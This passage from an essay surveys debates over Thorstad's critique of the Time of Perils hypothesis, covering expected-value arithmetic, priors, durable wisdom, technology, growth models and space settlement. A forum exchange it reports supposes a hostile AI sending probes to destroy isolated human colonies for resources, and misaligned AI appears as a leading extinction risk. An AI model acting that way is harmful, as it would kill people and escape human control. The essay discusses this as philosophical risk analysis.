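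Thorstad has softened his overall verdict on the Time of Perils hypothesis since he first published the argument. In the abstract of the March 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he called the hypothesis "probably false". In the 2023 article he says only that it is not well supported, although the section on wisdom is almost word for word the same. The version he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022 left that section out. It discussed space settlement and economic growth, and mentioned wisdom only as an argument that he had not addressed and that might be a good one. *Blog update* (Thorstad 2023) describes a nine-part series based on the working paper, with the main argument in the first six parts.

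The milder verdict fits Thorstad's argument about wisdom better. He finds serious gaps in the case that wisdom will make humanity safe, but those gaps don't show that it won't. He ends his discussion of wisdom by saying that we "cannot yet" base the Time of Perils hypothesis on the hope that humanity will become wiser, which leaves room for someone to supply the missing details.

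## Where the two sides part: how probable, how lasting and how complete the fall in risk must be

Someone could accept nearly everything Thorstad says about wisdom and still think that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. People who maximise expected value will pursue a small chance of an enormous benefit, so perhaps it is enough that wisdom *might* end the danger.

### How much credence is enough?

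*Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on Thorstad's blog Reflective Altruism, quotes an objection from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell. Chappell argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, whatever the other 99% looks like. He compares this to insuring your house even though you don't expect it to burn down. On this argument, Thorstad has to show that the Time of Perils hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely, not just that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

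Chappell is right about the logic, but the numbers depend heavily on which version of the hypothesis gets the 1%. Take the best case in Thorstad's table, where two perilous centuries give way to a risk of 0.01% per century, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160v. Someone who gives that case a 1% chance, and otherwise expects 20% risk forever, should value the action at

0.01 × 160v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 1.7v.

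This is seventeen times what the action would be worth without the hypothesis, but hardly astronomical. If the post-peril risk were one in a million per century, the same 1% credence would make the action worth about 160v. If it were one in a trillion, even a one-in-a-million credence would make the action worth 16,000v. The original 1.7v would also rise to about 1,600v if each safe century were worth a thousand of ours.

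Thorstad granted much of this in 2022, when a reader of the forum version of his paper asked about a small chance of a time of perils. He agreed that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version, with a very short perilous period and very low risk afterwards, would, on many assumptions, make reducing risk astronomically valuable. But he made four points in reply.

He began with what he calls "shedding zeroes", the idea that several doubts can together defeat the case for helping the far future even if none of them would alone. Suppose you think the best way of helping the far future is 10^15 times better than the best way of helping people now. If you give the Time of Perils hypothesis a credence of one in 100,000, you lose five of those fifteen zeroes. You may lose another because your moral theory could be wrong, and another because the future you save could be a bad one.

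Thorstad also said that the form of the hypothesis matters, because a future in which risk falls but occasionally flares up again is worth far less than one in which it stays low forever. His third point was that even if a small probability is enough, the hypothesis still needs an argument. He also thought its prior probability was very low, because few quantities in nature rise sharply, drop to almost nothing and then stay there forever. Before hearing any argument for it, he said, you might give it less than one chance in a million, or even in a billion.

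In the Reflective Altruism post, Thorstad puts the last two points more sharply. He accuses his opponents of a "nontrivial probability gambit", which is to assign a helpful probability to a claim without offering new evidence for it. As a parody, he invents the "time of carols", a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10^-100. Chappell replied that the time of carols is far less credible than a time of perils, and that Thorstad can't treat his own priors as the default and demand extensive argument from everyone else. He also said that his original post was about how expected value works and used 1% only as an illustration.

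The carols are a poor comparison, mainly because nobody wants them. As one forum commenter pointed out, most people don't want humanity to die out, and that probably won't change, so many of them will try to reduce the risk. This is a reason to give the hypothesis more than a negligible probability even if nobody can describe how the risk would fall. It doesn't show how far they will succeed, though, and a credence of 1% makes much difference only if the risk falls well below 0.01%.

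### Is a fall in risk unlikely to begin with?

Thorstad's remark about priors led to a separate argument on the forum. One commenter argued that pessimists, who already believe risk is high now, must also think it was low for most of history and rose recently. If risk had always been 20% per century, our species would have had less than one chance in 10^290 of surviving the roughly 3,000 centuries it has existed. From here, risk either stays high until we die out or comes down again, and the commenter saw no reason to think a fall much less likely than permanent danger. In the commenter's view, the surprising claim is that risk has risen so far, which pessimists already believe.

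Another commenter answered that Thorstad's doubt is narrower: he doubts that risk will fall both soon and very far. The commenter added that danger would also last under many simple patterns. If big changes in risk are rare, we should expect the present level to persist, and if risk swings up and down, the high levels will keep returning. The first commenter accepted much of this and allowed that priors alone might justify being 90% to 99.9% sure that the hypothesis is false, which leaves a 0.1% to 10% chance that it is true, far more than one in a million.

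The first commenter also compared humanity's situation with the dangers that individuals face. When someone shoots at you, or you catch a serious infection, your risk of death jumps, and then you either die or return roughly to normal. The risk rarely stays at one in four for long, but it also rarely falls far below where it started. For humanity, a normal risk would be roughly the 0.01% per century that Ord estimates for natural causes, which is low enough to give 160v if the fall is quick and certain. The comparison doesn't support a risk as low as one in a million. It is also imperfect, because wounds heal, while humanity is unlikely to forget how to make a dangerous virus.

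Reasoning from uncertainty can also mislead. Long survival would be evidence of low risk, so our estimate of the risk should fall over time even if the risk never changes. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 40% in every century or 0.01% in every century. The average for this century is 20%, and the estimate will fall as the centuries pass, which looks just like a time of perils. If we multiply the average risk by the average value of the future that follows survival, cutting this century's risk by a tenth seems to be worth about 125v.

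The correct answer is 0.1v, because risk is constant in both possible worlds and the action is worth 0.1v in each. The action has no long future to save in the dangerous world, and it can remove almost no risk in the safe one. A commenter on the forum warned against the mistake of combining the risk reduction from one kind of world with the long future from the other. The action is worth a lot only if the *same* world is dangerous now and safe later. Ignorance about the level of risk can't make a world safer over time, but growing wisdom could.

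### Would wisdom last?

Even if humanity becomes wise, it might not stay that way. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2022) argues in *Against Longtermism* that competition would prevent humanity from becoming permanently cautious. Caution requires sacrifices, and some groups will always do better by letting others make them. Those groups could adopt a profitable technology that carries, say, a one-in-a-thousand or one-in-a-million chance per year of destroying humanity, and flourish for a long time before it causes a disaster. The careful groups could try to suppress them, but that might take something like a war, which would be dangerous too.

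Schwitzgebel also doesn't think closer cooperation would solve the problem. People who cooperate very closely may come to depend on a single system for their food, or even for having children, and one miscalculation could then bring down everything. He expects many future generations to face a risk of perhaps 1% per century or more.

The argument from competition is strong because careful groups can't outlast a reckless group that causes extinction. Ordinarily a reckless company goes bankrupt and its careful rivals take over its customers, but if a reckless group destroys humanity, the careful groups die too. However, Schwitzgebel mentions two levels of risk, one in a thousand per year and one in a million per year. The first is almost 10% per century, which would ruin the value of the future. The second is about 0.01% per century, the level in the best row of Thorstad's table. So competition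 could keep humanity from becoming perfectly careful and still leave it careful enough to keep the risk that low.

Occasional relapses would also greatly lower the value of reducing risk now. Suppose that, in the case worth 160v, each safe century carries a 1% chance that humanity's wisdom fails and two more centuries of 20% risk follow. Humanity has a 36% chance of dying out in each relapse, so relapses add about 0.36% to the risk per century, which is 36 times the original 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth only about 4v. It would keep at least half of its 160v value only if relapses happened no more than about once in 3,600 centuries, a period longer than our species has existed.

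The result is very different if relapses become rarer over time, as they might if safety keeps improving as Ord hopes. If the 1% chance of a relapse shrinks by a tenth each century, the action is still worth more than 150v. The action can therefore be very valuable even if humanity is somewhat unreliable at first, as long as it becomes steadily more reliable.

This could happen through institutions that preserve themselves. In a comment on *Against Longtermism*, Drake Thomas suggested that there might be truly stable forms of government, or reliably aligned AI, that would protect human values far better than any modern institution can. Thomas thought it premature to say that humanity will never find any, given a millennium or two to look. Schwitzgebel agreed that the argument perhaps shouldn't be decisive on its own, and told another commenter that 1% may be a reasonable estimate of the chance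 of permanently low risk. But he thought the most plausible route was for humanity to spread among the stars, which has little to do with wisdom.

The researcher Carl Shulman is more confident. Commenting on the forum version of Thorstad's paper, he argued that advanced technology makes very stable policies possible. For instance, the same AI police could enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. He expects the world to keep changing until it reaches some stable situation. Extinction is also stable, so a lot depends on which comes first. Suppose that humanity faces a 20% risk each century, and that each century it survives gives it a 5% chance of locking in a risk of 0.01%. It then has a one-in-six chance of reaching safety before it dies out, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 42v. If humanity instead had to wait exactly twenty centuries for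 safety, the same cut would be worth only 3v. The average wait is the same in both cases, but most of the value in the first comes from the chance that safety arrives early.

Thorstad finds such permanence hard to believe. Discussing another model in *High risk, low reward*, he asks whether we are to imagine that institutions founded today will last, or "spawn descendants", for millions of years. Permanence could itself be a disaster, since Ord counts tyranny and permanently locking in bad values among the risks humanity faces. Humanity would need a lot of wisdom to choose what to lock in, though perhaps much less afterwards.

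### Must wisdom do the work alone?

Shulman's case for a fall in risk mostly concerns technology. He thinks it quite likely that the risk will approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, and gives several reasons:

- Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters.
- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would protect them from pandemics.
- Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter.
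- Local production would let economies regrow after a disruption.
- Settlements in space would survive a disaster on Earth.
- Aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI.

Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a robust state, and says Thorstad's argument works only if it is nearly certain that humanity won't.

Several of these measures would work whether or not people were wise. A machine that sterilises the air in an office protects the people inside even if they never think about future generations, and it would be hard to turn into a weapon, unlike the asteroid deflection system that worries Thorstad. Humanity might then need only enough wisdom to build the protective technologies before the dangerous ones. The best case in Thorstad's table requires a 2,000-fold fall in risk, so if technology reduced risk 100-fold, wisdom would have to reduce it only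 a further 20-fold.

But the reductions multiply like this only if they apply to *all* the main dangers. Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and attributes about ten percentage points of that to misaligned AI. If humanity eliminated every other danger but did nothing about AI, a risk of 10% would remain. At 10% per century, the whole future is worth only nine centuries. So the items on Shulman's list have to be individually plausible and together cover almost every danger, including those from technologies that nobody has invented yet.

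### Growth and space

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model offers an economic reason for risk to fall. Society divides its workers between producing consumer goods, C, and producing safety, H, and the risk at any time is

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where δ̄, ε and β are constants. The more people consume, the higher the risk, and the more safety they produce, the lower it is. As people grow richer, an extra television matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so it makes sense to move workers into safety. If ε and β are equal, then doubling both consumption and safety leaves the risk unchanged, and any shift towards safety lowers it. Aschenbrenner proves that under a range of assumptions the risk rises for a while and then falls exponentially towards zero, provided that society divides its resources in the best way.

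Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's growth argument one of the best for the Time of Perils hypothesis, but he doubts that it fits the risks pessimists care about. The risk of engineered pandemics comes from advances in biology, not from consumption. If technology replaces consumption as the source of risk, Aschenbrenner's proofs no longer apply, because safety also depends on technology. Thorstad also doubts that real societies would spend the best amount on safety, given short election cycles, common biases and the temptation to let other countries pay. This last doubt brings the argument back to wisdom, because even if growth makes safety affordable, people still have to choose to spend money on it.

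Settling space would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Thorstad points out that natural risks make up very little of the total risk. He doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" could stop a superintelligent machine that controlled all life on Earth, and he thinks terrorists who could infect everyone on Earth could probably get their virus to Mars too. Settlements around distant stars might be safer, because a catastrophe could take years to reach them, but he thinks humanity won't have them for many millennia.

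Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that not every settlement has to survive. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and cut off contact. A dangerous idea or computer program can't spread by radio to people who refuse to listen. Rendall thinks that even ten settlements within the solar system might include some that isolated themselves in this way.

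This would reverse Schwitzgebel's problem, in which the most reckless group on a planet can doom everyone. Among isolated settlements, the most careful group could save the species, so humanity as a whole wouldn't need to become wise. But some disasters could strike all the settlements together. If ten settlements each had an independent 20% risk of destruction per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. Adding a 1% chance of something that killed everyone everywhere would raise the total risk to about 1%. A commenter on Rendall's post thought hostile AI could be such a threat, since it could send automated probes to hunt down the colonies. Rendall answered that an attacker would need strange motives to go after hermits, and that distance would probably favour the defenders. The commenter replied that distance would be little help, because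 a present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years and colonies there would be more fragile than cities on Earth. The commenter added that an AI willing to kill isolated islanders on Earth, perhaps to take every available resource, would have the same reason to attack a colony on Pluto.

### The route through artificial intelligence

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets aside the important argument that advanced AI might end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that could manage every other risk. He says this argument raises too many conceptual and empirical questions for one paper. He told readers of the forum version that if the other arguments fail, it becomes more important to get this one right. Chappell reports that Thorstad has elsewhere called the idea that superintelligent AI might radically improve safety "gag-inducingly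 counterintuitive". Chappell considers this a failure of imagination.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall gives a 5% or 10% chance that something, whether a benign AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development, will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why he hadn't said 0.5% or 50%, he answered that it was his subjective judgement, and that he felt fairly confident 0.5% was too low. If the peril lasts two centuries and the risk afterwards is 0.01%, a 5% credence makes cutting this century's risk by a tenth worth about 8v. Rendall therefore also needs the safe world to be much safer than that, or much better than ours.

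If a benign AI controlled the world, humanity would have less need for some of Ord's civilizational virtues. For example, people wouldn't have to stay patient for a million years if the AI could carry out long-term plans for them. But they would still have to build the AI correctly, possibly in a hurry and while competing with one another. The AI route therefore requires much less total wisdom than Ord's, but much sooner.
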